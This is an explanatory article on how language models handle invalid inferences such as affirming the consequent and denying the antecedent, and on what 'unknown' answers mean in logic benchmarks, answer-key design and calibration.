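# Abstention and "Unknown" Answers by Language Models on Invalid Inferences

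## Invalid inferences and what "unknown" can mean

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text and then continues text that a user gives it. Users often ask a model whether a conclusion follows from stated facts. When the conclusion does not follow, the model may accept it anyway, reject it, or answer "unknown". An "unknown" is hard to judge because it can be either the correct answer or an abstention, in which the model declines to commit to any answer, whatever the correct answer is. Researchers value abstention because a model that abstains does not make something up, but a model that abstains on a question with a plain answer also fails its user.

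### The four conditional forms

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Any other deductive argument is invalid. Validity does not require true premises. The argument "All toasters are gold, and all gold things are time machines, so all toasters are time machines" is valid even though both premises are false.

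Much of the research on invalid inference uses conditionals, sentences of the form "if A then B". Logicians call A the antecedent and B the consequent. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, use the example "If it rains, the ground is wet". A second premise can affirm or deny either half of that sentence, which gives four forms:

| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
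| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modus ponens | It is raining. | The ground is wet. | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The ground is not wet. | It is not raining. | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | The ground is wet. | It is raining. | No |
| Denying the antecedent | It is not raining. | The ground is not wet. | No |

A truth table shows why the last two fail. It lists every combination of rain and wet ground. In standard logic, the conditional is false only when it rains and the ground stays dry. The two right-hand columns below test affirming the consequent.

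| Row | It rains (A) | Ground is wet (B) | If A then B | Both premises true? | Conclusion (A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | true | true | true | yes | true |
| 2 | true | false | false | no | true |
| 3 | false | true | true | yes | **false** |
| 4 | false | false | true | no | false |

In row 3, the sky is clear, a sprinkler is running, and the ground is wet. Both premises of affirming the consequent are true in this row, but its conclusion, that it is raining, is false. One such row is enough to make a form invalid. Row 3 also shows that denying the antecedent is invalid, since it is not raining and the ground is still wet. Modus ponens is valid because its premises are both true only in row 1, where the ground is wet. Modus tollens is valid because its premises are both true only in row 4, where it is not raining.

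Ordinary speakers usually mean more by "if" than the table captures. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists causal dependence, relevance, order in time and the speaker's expectations among the things an everyday conditional conveys. Some listeners also hear "if" as "if and only if", which rules out row 3 and makes the inference from wet ground to rain valid. So a person or a model that affirms the consequent can be reasoning correctly from a stronger premise than the one written. Whoever writes the answer key has to decide how to treat such readings, along with the probabilistic one, on which wet ground only makes rain more likely.

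### Invalid, false and open

An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion, because invalidity means only that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that all popes reside at the Vatican, John Paul II resides at the Vatican, and therefore John Paul II is a pope. The conclusion was true, even though the same form of argument would prove that the Earth is a basketball because both are round. Rejecting a conclusion because someone argued for it badly is itself a fallacy. A model commits this fallacy if it correctly labels the wet-ground argument invalid and then concludes that it is not raining, an answer no better supported than "it is raining".

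The premises of an invalid argument sometimes rule out its conclusion rather than leave it undetermined. Suppose someone concludes that it is raining from the premises "If it rains, the ground is wet" and "The ground is not wet". The argument is invalid, and the premises entail that it is not raining.

These cases can be sorted mechanically with the truth table, using only the rows in which every premise is true. If the conclusion is true in all of those rows, it follows. If it is false in all of them, its negation follows. If it is true in some and false in others, neither follows, and "unknown" is the correct verdict. This is the verdict for both affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent. The premises of affirming the consequent are all true in rows 1 and 3, with rain in one and no rain in the other. The premises of denying the antecedent are all true in rows 3 and 4, with wet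 ground in one and dry ground in the other.

The correct reply therefore depends on the question. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) give two premises, that a desk is pink if it is cool and that the desk is pink, and the conclusion that the desk is cool. They ask whether the reasoning is valid or invalid, and the correct reply is definitely "invalid". If they instead asked whether the desk is cool, with the options "true", "false" and "unknown", the correct reply would be "unknown".

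Some answer formats make it hard to tell whether a model is judging if a conclusion follows or if it is true. Ozeki and colleagues asked seven models whether a conclusion follows and let them answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined". All 200 items are labelled "yes" or "no", so "undetermined" never matches the label. Most of the models rarely chose it, but Olmo-3.1-32b-instruct did so on up to 95% of instances. One of the patterns is "It is raining, therefore it is raining and it is cold". The expected answer is "no", because the conclusion does not follow. A model that answers "undetermined" may have failed to reason at all, or it may have correctly answered a different question, whether it is cold. The percentage of "undetermined" answers does not show which of these happened.

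### Three meanings of one word

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. Under its scheme, a system abstains when the query is unanswerable, when the model lacks confidence in its answer, or when an answer may conflict with human values. This grouping is too coarse for logic items. Someone who says that the premises do not settle whether it is raining has made a definite claim, which a truth table can confirm or refute. That claim is an answer and should be distinguished from a refusal to answer.

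*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) divides unanswerable questions further. Some, such as a request to divide by zero, break a formal rule. Some assume something false. Others could have a correct answer, but the evidence provided does not determine it. Affirming the consequent belongs in this last group.

Three models might all reply "unknown" to this item: "If it rains, the ground is wet. The ground is wet. Is it raining? Answer true, false or unknown."

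Model A checks the possible cases, finds rain in one and a sprinkler in another, and answers that the premises allow both. This is a correct answer about what the premises allow. Model A can have near-total confidence in it and still be uncertain whether it rained.

Model B fails to track the direction of the conditional and reaches no result. Its "unknown" means that it cannot solve the item.

Model C assigns "true" an 80% chance of being correct. The instructions award one point for a correct answer and nothing for an abstention, and deduct nine points for an error. Answering would earn 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so model C should abstain. Without the penalty, answering would earn 0.8 points on average, and model C should answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that test-setters state such scoring rules in the prompt so that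 a model can take them into account. Model C answers "unknown" to avoid risking an error, and whether it should do so depends on the penalty as much as on the item.

All three models are right under an answer key that lists "unknown" as correct, although B and C abstained and C was leaning towards a wrong answer. Changing the second premise to "The ground is not wet" makes the correct answer "false", which model A gives. If B still cannot work out the problem and C is still too unsure to answer, both reply "unknown" again. Their replies are now false abstentions, meaning "unknown" answers to an item with a determinate correct answer.

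There is some evidence that a model's internal activity differs depending on its grounds for abstaining. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) found distinct but partly overlapping patterns of activity for ambiguous questions and for questions beyond a model's knowledge. The study used two small models and no logic items, so the result is at most suggestive for a case like A and B.

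An "unknown" answer may also have none of these meanings. It may come from a trained default, which is a tendency to answer "unknown" that results from training or the prompt's format and reflects neither the item's logic nor the model's uncertainty. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that merely listing "unknown" among the options can trigger this default. Asking the model to explain its answer is not much help. When models had answered "unknown" on items that did have a true-or-false answer, the researchers asked them whether the cause was their own ability or the item. The models chose the item in 94.6% to 100% of cases.

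People can also misread an "unknown" answer. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) interprets many "unknown" replies in a legal task as a sign that models were assessing their own uncertainty, but it also reports that models often answered "unknown" when the text plainly stated the answer. Excess caution or a default learned in training could explain that.

### Training and calibration

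Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage can affect when it replies "unknown". In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of a huge corpus, which produces a base model. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on example requests and replies so that it follows instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely.

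*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for one family of open models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Instruction tuning followed, then training on pairs of better and worse replies, then reinforcement learning. For the larger model, training the base model took about 47 days and the later stages took about nine.

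Those later stages can conflate different meanings of "unknown". Ling and colleagues point out that one training example may end in "unknown" because the problem has no determinate answer, and another because the problem was too hard, yet both provide the same training signal. They offer this as an explanation for the false abstentions they observed. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training examples.

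Whether an abstention is sensible also depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are correct. In an illustration that Kalai and colleagues borrow from the statistician Philip Dawid, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Similarly, a model that gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.7, is calibrated if 70 of them are correct. If only 50 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

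Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration differs from accuracy. Calibration is also not sufficient for good abstention. Suppose a second calibrated model answers 60 items at confidence 0.9 and 40 at confidence 0.4. It gets 54 of the first group and 16 of the second right, for a total of 70, the same as the model above. But the second model can abstain on the 40 doubtful items and be right on 90% of the rest, while the model above, with its uniform confidence of 0.7, has no basis for choosing which items to leave out.

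Instruction tuning tends to worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than their base models in every chat format tested. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that a model can express confidence through the probabilities it assigns to words, a stated figure, or behaviour such as hedging and refusing, and that these signals can conflict. An observer who treats every "unknown" as a sign of low confidence will therefore misread model A, which had high confidence in its answer.

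### What an observer can infer from the word

It is hard to tell from the word "unknown" alone whether an answer is a verdict, an abstention or a trained default, and the meaning of a test score depends on which it is. On a test with equal numbers of the four conditional forms and the options "true", "false" and "unknown", a program that always prints "unknown" without reading the items gets half of them right, including all the invalid arguments.

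Real models do better than that program. Across three models and two sets of logic problems, Ling and colleagues recorded "unknown" on 85.1% of the items where it was correct and on 34.5% of the items where the correct answer was true or false, so the models were plainly responding to the logic to some extent. But the share of "unknown" replies that are correct still depends on the mix of items. At these rates, if "unknown" is the correct answer to half the items, about 71% of the "unknown" replies are correct. If it is the correct answer to one item in ten, the figure falls to about 22%, even though the model hasn't changed. Even the correct replies may include some from models that, like B and C, matched the key without working out the item.

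## Deciding the correct answer for each test item

The writer of a test item has to choose a response format, how to treat facts the item leaves out, and what "if" means. Any of these choices can make "unknown" the wrong answer where it would otherwise be correct.

### Response formats

Researchers mostly use three formats. In the first, the model judges an argument valid or invalid. In the second, it labels a conclusion true, false or unknown. In the third, it sees only the premises and must supply a conclusion or answer "nothing follows". The table shows an example of each, using the premise "If it rains, the ground is wet".

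| Second premise | Conclusion to judge | Valid or invalid? | True, false or unknown? | What follows? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is raining. | The ground is wet. | valid | true | The ground is wet. |
| The ground is not wet. | It is raining. | invalid | false | It is not raining. |
| The ground is wet. | It is raining. | invalid | unknown | Nothing follows. |

When the only answers are "valid" and "invalid", a model can get full marks without distinguishing conclusions that the premises refute from those they leave undecided. Adding "unknown" as an answer separates the two cases, but it also lets a model match the answer key by abstaining, as models B and C did.

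"Nothing follows" can be a correct answer only if there is a list of permitted conclusions, because something follows from any premises. For example, if the ground is wet, then the ground is wet or today is Tuesday. Syllogisms come with such a list. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) defines a syllogism as two premises that relate three terms, such as artists, bakers and chemists. Each premise uses "all", "some", "none" or "some are not", and the terms can be arranged in four orders, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 syllogisms. For 27 of them, at least one valid conclusion links the two terms that never appear in the same premise. For the other 37, the expected answer is "nothing follows". The paper's human data came from an experiment in which 139 people chose among eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows".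 The language models almost never answered "nothing follows".

Even the figure of 37 depends on a convention. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", Eisape and colleagues accept the conclusion "some chemists are not artists", which follows only if at least one baker exists. In modern first-order logic, the formal language of most automatic provers, "all bakers are chemists" is true even if there are no bakers, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A test-writer who takes the answer key from a psychology textbook and checks it with a prover will find disagreements between the two that have nothing to do with the model.

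The correct answer depends on the question's wording as much as its format. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 28 models about arguments such as "Cats are cute; Chuck is a cat; so Chuck is cute". If the question is whether one can "defeasibly infer" the conclusion, meaning draw it for now and withdraw it if Chuck proves an exception, the correct answer is yes. If the question is whether the conclusion "deductively follows", the correct answer is no, because "cats are cute" allows exceptions. Changing the premise to "all cats are cute" makes the answer to the deductive question yes. On arguments of this form, the models averaged 80.5% correct on the defeasible question, 25.1% on the deductive question, and 74.8% on the deductive question with "all" added. The models could reply only yes or no, so these scores mean they said yes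 to the deductive question about three times in four, with or without "all". The scores reflect a failure to notice the wording, and a test-writer who also missed it would have marked many of the wrong replies correct.

### Missing facts

In logic, the closed-world assumption treats whatever the premises do not state or imply as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The closed-world assumption suits a complete train timetable, because a train that is not listed does not run. The open-world assumption suits a traveller's notes, because a train they leave out may well run.

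*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) presents a test in which only this assumption changes. One item contains one fact, that Service F passed its unit tests, and one rule, that a service may deploy to production if it passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. There is no information about whether Service F has approval. The question is whether it may deploy.

To label each item, the researchers first apply the rules to the facts until no new statements follow. If the result includes the target statement, the label is "true". If not, they then check whether the item explicitly denies the target, in which case the label is "false". Otherwise, the label depends on the assumption stated in the prompt. For Service F, the label is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. In a local version, the prompt lists the kinds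 of fact on which the record is complete. The label is then "false" if permission to deploy is on that list and "unknown" if it is not.

The same procedure gives surprising labels for the two invalid conditional forms. Given "If it rains, the ground is wet" and "The ground is wet", a closed-world key marks "it is raining" as false, not unknown, because nothing states or implies that it is raining. If the second premise is instead "It is not raining", nothing states or implies that the ground is wet. The key therefore marks "the ground is wet" as false and "the ground is not wet" as correct, even though this inference, denying the antecedent, is a fallacy in standard logic.

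Well-known datasets differ on how to label a hypothesis that does not follow from the premises. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) describes RuleTaker, a dataset of simple rules and facts, as labelling a hypothesis true if it follows and false otherwise. *ProofWriter* (2020) has a closed-world version that uses this convention and an open-world version that also allows "unknown". The original paper on the closed-world assumption, quoted in *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024), shows that treating unprovable statements as false can produce contradictions. If the only premise is "It is raining or it is snowing", neither half is provable, so both count as false, which makes the premise false too.

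Models do not always follow the assumption they are given. A program that treats every gap the same way, regardless of the prompt, gets 70% of all ClosureBench items right, because many items have the same label under every assumption. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 95.6% overall but only 57.0% on local items where the record was complete and "false" was correct. It often answered "unknown" on these items, which is a false abstention. Llama 4 Maverick got 99.7% of the same items right, so unclear wording is unlikely to explain Mistral's errors.

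### How FOLIO and FLD assign "unknown"

Two datasets produce an open-world "unknown" in different ways. For the first, *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022), students and researchers trained in logic wrote short sets of premises, with conclusions labelled true, false or unknown. Some writers started from random Wikipedia pages, and others filled in templates made from chained syllogisms. The writers also translated every sentence into first-order logic, and reviewers added common knowledge that a proof needed, for example that if place A is inside place B and B is inside place C, then A is inside C. An inference program then checked the labels against the formulas. The dataset contains 1,430 conclusions for 487 sets of premises.

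One FOLIO item contains a clear case of denying the antecedent. Its premises include "Butterflies have thin antennae", "A moth is not a butterfly" and "Cerura vinula is a moth", and its conclusion is that Cerura vinula does not have thin antennae. The label is "unknown" because the premises allow moths to have thin antennae too, but GPT-4 answered "true".

FOLIO's labels reflect the judgments of trained logicians rather than ordinary readers. Computer science students who knew first-order logic matched 95.98% of the test labels, while high school and community college students matched 61.82%. The gap could come from mistakes in long chains of reasoning, different readings of the sentences, or both, and the scores don't distinguish between these causes.

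The labels also contain errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) ran FOLIO's original formulas through Z3, an automatic solver, and got a different label from the published one 18% of the time. Most of the disagreements came from faulty formulas, but the curators also corrected the labels of 8.4% of the dataset. About 2% of cases depended on background knowledge that a reader may not be entitled to assume, and the curators now tag items that need it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found another mislabelled item and suggests that a wrongly translated premise may have caused it.

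*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) re-checked FOLIO with the theorem prover Vampire. The prover tries to derive the conclusion and then its negation, and if both attempts fail, the label is "uncertain". This test is right in principle, but a prover can also fail because it runs out of time. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence that a conclusion doesn't follow than a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The cleaning procedure also repairs formulas until they yield the expected label, so if that label was wrong, the repair can distort the formula to fit it.

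Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, use a program to build the items in FLD (Formal Logic Deduction). The program first generates a proof and then turns its starting points into the facts of the item. To make an "unknown" item, it randomly deletes some of those facts so that the rest neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis. For example, if a proof of C uses the facts A, "if A then B" and "if B then C", deleting "if A then B" makes the correct answer "unknown".

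The program also adds distractors that resemble the real facts. Alongside "if A and B then C", it may add "if A and C then B". If the program then deletes the first rule and leaves the facts A and B, a model that concludes C from the distractor has affirmed the consequent. However, such cases arise by chance. FLD's "unknown" items mostly test whether a model notices a missing step, and a model could do that well and still commit the fallacy. FLD's great advantage is that it fills the formulas with random phrases such as "the hamburger" and "an Earthquake occurs", so a model cannot use knowledge of the world to find the answer.

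### When "if" means "if and only if"

A parent says, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50." Later the child has the $50, and an observer concludes that the child mowed the lawn. In standard logic, this inference is invalid because it affirms the consequent. But an offer like this usually means that the child gets the money only if they mow the lawn. The observer has probably understood the parent that way, which makes the inference valid. A test-writer who marks it wrong is penalising a correct inference from the premise as most listeners would understand it.

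There is strong evidence that people interpret conditionals this way. In an earlier study, Evcen and Barner found that English speakers gave such sentences the "if and only if" reading about 82% of the time. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* repeated the test with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, participants read that the lawn has not been mown and that Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". They then answered whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money. People gave the "if and only if" answer, which is "no" in this example, more than 88% of the time.

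People do not read every "if" this way. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" does not suggest that there is no pizza if John is not hungry. Linguists call such sentences biscuit conditionals. When told that John was not hungry, people still said there was pizza 57% of the time, close to the 58% in the earlier study.

The researchers gave the same items to 25 models in late 2025. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the truth table for both kinds of sentence. Eight treated both kinds as "if and only if". One of these, Llama 3.3, gave the expected answer on 97.2% of the lawn-type items and 16.7% of the pizza-type items. The other five were mixed, and almost no model switched readings as people do.

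This study's scoring is the reverse of FOLIO's. The researchers count "no" as the correct answer about Paul's money, so a model that points out that Paul may have been paid for something else is marked wrong, whereas FOLIO's convention would mark it right. Neither key is mistaken, because this study tests what speakers convey and FOLIO tests what their sentences entail. But a low score in this study is not evidence of poor logic. The study's critical items all test denying the antecedent, in which the antecedent is given as false and the question is about the consequent. An "if and only if" reading should also license affirming the consequent, but the study did not test that.

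However, the objection does not excuse every case of affirming the consequent. Listeners infer the "only if" part, and a speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as in "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50, and you can also earn it by washing the car." The inference is also much less natural where other causes are obvious, as with rain and wet ground. A tester can check whether a model reads "if" as "if and only if", because such a model should also accept denying the antecedent on the same content. If it accepts "the ground is wet, so it is raining" but answers "unknown" when told that it is not raining and asked whether the ground is wet, that reading does not explain its answers.

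### What "unknown" leaves out

People also use conditionals to express likelihood. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) draws on research in which people rated 144 conditionals of the form "If A, then B", set in everyday scenarios. Ratings depended on how probable B is given A and on whether A has any bearing on B. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds odd even if the TV almost certainly works. Four language models were also sensitive to both factors, though less consistently than people.

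On a probabilistic reading, affirming the consequent can be a reasonable use of evidence. Suppose that 10% of a group have flu, that everyone with flu has a fever, and that 20% of those without flu have a fever as well. In symbols, P(flu) = 0.1, P(fever given flu) = 1 and P(fever given no flu) = 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person with a fever has flu:

P(flu given fever) = (1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.1 / 0.28 ≈ 0.36

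Among 1,000 people, 100 have flu and a fever, and 180 have a fever without flu. So 100 of the 280 people with a fever have flu. A fever therefore raises the probability of flu from 10% to about 36%.

"Unknown" is the right answer to whether flu follows from the fever. But it doesn't convey how much the fever raises the probability of flu, which might be what the person asking needs, as in diagnosis from symptoms. Answering "yes, it's flu" would be wrong for 64% of the feverish people. The argument's form doesn't determine how good that guess is, because the probability also depends on how common flu is in the group. If half the group had flu, the same calculation would put the probability of flu given a fever at 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%.

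Philosophers use the term "inference to the best explanation" for reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that would best account for it. Unlike in deduction, new facts can overturn the conclusion. The best explanation can also be less likely than not. If the other 180 fevers come from ten illnesses with 18 cases each, flu is the most likely single explanation of a fever but is probably not the cause.

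A probabilistic answer key would also have to change the answers for the valid forms. If only 90% of people with flu had a fever, a person without a fever would still have a 1.4% chance of flu, so modus tollens would no longer justify an unqualified "false".

### Denying the antecedent as evidence

In *Addressing Logical Fallacies In Scientific Reasoning From Large Language Models* (December 2025), Walker, Davidson and colleagues proposed to use denying the antecedent in training. They accept that it is a fallacy in formal logic but argue that learning "not A" still gives information about B. The flu figures support their argument. In the whole group, 28% have a fever, compared with 20% of those without flu, so ruling out flu raises the probability of no fever from 72% to 80%.

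The training method goes well beyond this. Besides rewarding a model for predicting B from A, it adds the following penalty for every pair, where p is the probability that the model gives to B when A is false:

penalty = −log(1 − p)

This penalty is smallest when p is zero, so it would push a model to say that nobody without flu has a fever, although 20% do. A penalty based on actual outcomes would average −0.2 log p − 0.8 log(1 − p), which is smallest at the true rate, p = 0.2. As written, the method would train a model to commit the fallacy instead of learning the probability. Walker and colleagues offer a proof that their training makes a model rate B as more likely given A than given "not A". That is a sensible goal, but probabilities of 1 with flu and 0.2 without it already meet it. They have not trained a model this way.

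The answer key for their experiment is also flawed. The researchers took 200 statements of the form "A implies B" from medicine and environmental science, rearranged and negated the parts to make eight versions of each, and asked four models whether each version was correct. They counted only the original as valid, but "not B implies not A" is logically equivalent to "A implies B", as modus tollens shows. Gemma 3 accepted 59% of the medical statements in this form, and the researchers scored every acceptance as an error.

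The confusion probably comes from the statements themselves. One of them is that traumatic brain injury implies post-traumatic stress disorder. Strictly, this is false, because not everyone with such an injury develops the disorder. The statement is plausible if "implies" means "raises the risk of", but then true/false labels from propositional logic no longer apply. The models also received each statement without premises, so they may have been reporting medical beliefs rather than drawing inferences.

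### Wording that settles the answer

Test-writers can remove most of these ambiguities in the item itself. FOLIO's writers did some of this for "or": they used "either A or B" when they meant exactly one, and could add "or both" when they meant at least one. The same care with "if" and with missing facts gives an item like this:

> Treat the two statements below as true and use no other facts. "If X, then Y" means that Y is true whenever X is true. Y may also be true when X is false. Anything the statements leave open may be true or false. Statements: If the patient has flu, the patient has a fever. The patient has a fever. Conclusion: The patient has flu. Answer "true" if the statements guarantee the conclusion, "false" if they rule it out, and "unknown" if they do neither.

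The correct answer is now "unknown", and what speakers usually mean no longer justifies answering "true". The opening instructions should appear on every item, including valid ones, because a reminder that Y may have other causes would give the answer away if it appeared only on invalid items. Companion items test whether the model's answers change with the statements. If the second statement becomes "The patient does not have a fever", the answer is "false". If the first becomes "The patient has a fever if and only if the patient has flu", the original item's answer is "true".

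A test-writer who wants to know whether a model can weigh evidence should use a separate item, giving the three flu rates and asking how likely a patient with a fever is to have flu. The correct answer to that item is about 36%, and "unknown" is wrong.

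## Testing whether a model tells invalid arguments from valid ones

A test needs valid arguments as well as invalid ones, because a program that always answers "unknown" gets every invalid argument right. The two kinds should differ only in their logic.

### Matched items

This pair of items meets that standard:

> If the lamp is on, the door is locked. The door is locked. Is the lamp on?
>
> If the door is locked, the lamp is on. The door is locked. Is the lamp on?

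The first item affirms the consequent, so the correct answer is "unknown". The second is modus ponens, so the correct answer is "true". The items contain the same words and have the same second premise and question. A model that responds only to the topic, the length or the plausibility of the conclusion will give both the same answer and get one wrong.

Negation can also be a cue to the answer. If every invalid item denied the antecedent and every valid item were a modus ponens, a model could get full marks by treating "not" as a sign of invalidity. Using all four conditional forms removes this cue, because one valid form and one invalid form have a negative second premise. Kean and Boix-Adsera also built each form from both "if A then B" and "if A then not B", phrased the rule in 14 ways, and used both made-up and ordinary words. This gave 10,720 items, half of them valid.

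### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose a tester gives models D and E 100 valid and 100 invalid items. Both models answer "unknown" on 90 of the invalid items. Of the valid items, model D answers "unknown" on 10 and model E on 60. These are false abstentions. All other answers to the valid items are correct.

The invalid items alone show no difference between the models. With the valid items included, a tester can calculate two quantities from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a model separates the two kinds of item. Response bias, written c, measures how ready it is to say "unknown" whatever the item. If H is the share of invalid items that get "unknown" and F is the share of valid items that do, then:

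d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) = 0, z(0.6) ≈ 0.25, z(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and z(0.1) ≈ −1.28. Model D's sensitivity is therefore 1.28 − (−1.28) ≈ 2.6, and model E's is 1.28 − 0.25 ≈ 1.0.

| | Model D | Model E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Unknown" on 100 invalid items | 90 | 90 |
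| "Unknown" on 100 valid items | 10 | 60 |
| Accuracy on all 200 items | 90% | 65% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | −0.8 |

A negative c means that a model leans towards answering "unknown". Model E does, but its lower d′ shows that it is also worse at telling the items apart.

A program that always says "unknown" has H = F = 1, for which z is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count of "unknown" answers and 1 to each total number of items before calculating z. H and F remain equal, so d′ is zero. The formula also assumes that the model's internal scores for valid and invalid items follow bell curves of equal width, so a tester should treat d′ as an approximation.

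### Early models avoided "nothing follows"

The tests published in 2024 found a strong bias in the opposite direction to model E's. In Eisape and colleagues' experiment with syllogisms, the best of Google's PaLM 2 models was right about 75% of the time on the 27 premise pairs that have a conclusion, compared with roughly 50% for people. On the other 37, where the correct answer is "nothing follows", the models' accuracy was close to 0%. A model with those two scores would get about 32% of all 64 pairs right, while a program that always prints "nothing follows" would get 58%. People were also reluctant to choose "nothing follows", but much less so.

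The prompt, which told the models to think step by step, was partly responsible for their aversion to answering "nothing follows". The researchers report that the aversion was particularly severe with this prompt, and they describe another way of asking that could elicit that answer.

Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, found the same aversion in Meta's Llama models. They filled all 64 premise pairs with ten sets of real terms, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, and offered nine possible answers in random order. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The figures for people come from earlier studies.

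| | Pairs with a valid conclusion | Pairs where nothing follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 44.6% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 70.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 78.2% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 58.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 54.4% | 32.5% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues say that instruction tuning helped on invalid items but reduced accuracy on valid ones. That was true of most models, but the smaller Llama 3 improved on both.

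The smaller base model's errors followed a pattern that psychologists call the atmosphere effect, in which a reasoner picks a conclusion whose quantifier fits those in the premises. Given "some artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists", the reasoner concludes that some artists are chemists, although the bakers who are artists may not be the ones who are chemists. This rule predicted 83% of the model's errors on invalid items and 92% of its correct answers on valid ones. Because the rule always produces a conclusion, it would also explain why the model almost never said that nothing follows.

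Worked examples in the prompt didn't help. Even with five examples that had the same pair of quantified premises as the test item, the model got only 1.4% of the invalid items right, although copying the examples' answer would have been enough. Further training on syllogisms with made-up words raised this to 97%, and the model got 95% of valid items right. After the same training, Pythia, a smaller model, had a misleading score of 94% on invalid items. The scoring gave credit if any stated conclusion was correct, and 70% of Pythia's answers combined "nothing follows" with a conclusion that contradicted it.

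### Accepting valid and invalid arguments alike

Models made similar errors on specialised content. *SylloBio-NLI* (Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight open models could tell if conclusions about which genes belong to which biological pathways followed from their premises. Without worked examples, average accuracy ranged from 70% on a form of modus ponens to 23% on disjunctive syllogism ("A or B; not A; therefore B"). Guessing would give 50%.

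Scores so far below chance mostly reflect replies in the wrong format. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B produced irrelevant text on 86% of the items and scored 11% overall, but it was right about four times in five when it followed the instruction. When given worked examples, Gemma 7B, a base model from Google, followed the format every time and accepted every valid argument, so it would have scored perfectly on a test made only of valid arguments. However, only 55% of the arguments it accepted were valid. Together with its accuracy of 60%, this implies that it accepted nearly four-fifths of the invalid arguments.

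Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, used matched pairs to test whether base models distinguish modus ponens from affirming the consequent. Every prompt began with a conditional such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and ended with "Therefore," for the model to continue. The second premise was "Ann had lunch" in the valid version and "Sam made dinner" in the invalid one. Combining 20 pairs of names with 380 pairs of activities gave 7,600 matched pairs. For each version, the researchers counted how often the model continued with the half of the conditional missing from the second premise.

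Most of the 13 models completed the argument on most prompts, both valid and invalid. They concluded that Sam made dinner in the valid version and, about as readily, that Ann had lunch in the invalid one. A few models completed the invalid version less often, but they hadn't recognised the fallacy. The researchers read these models' outputs and found near-misses, such as a wrong tense or a mixture of the two activities.

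The researchers argue that this is not evidence of good or bad reasoning. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, which includes mistakes, such as a wrong answer that a textbook prints to explain why it is wrong. The model could also produce the observed pattern by naming the person who has been mentioned only once and then copying the words that followed that name before. This would give a valid conclusion in one version and a fallacy in the other. On this view, the valid conclusions are as accidental as the invalid ones, and the errors may not remain after the model is trained to follow instructions.

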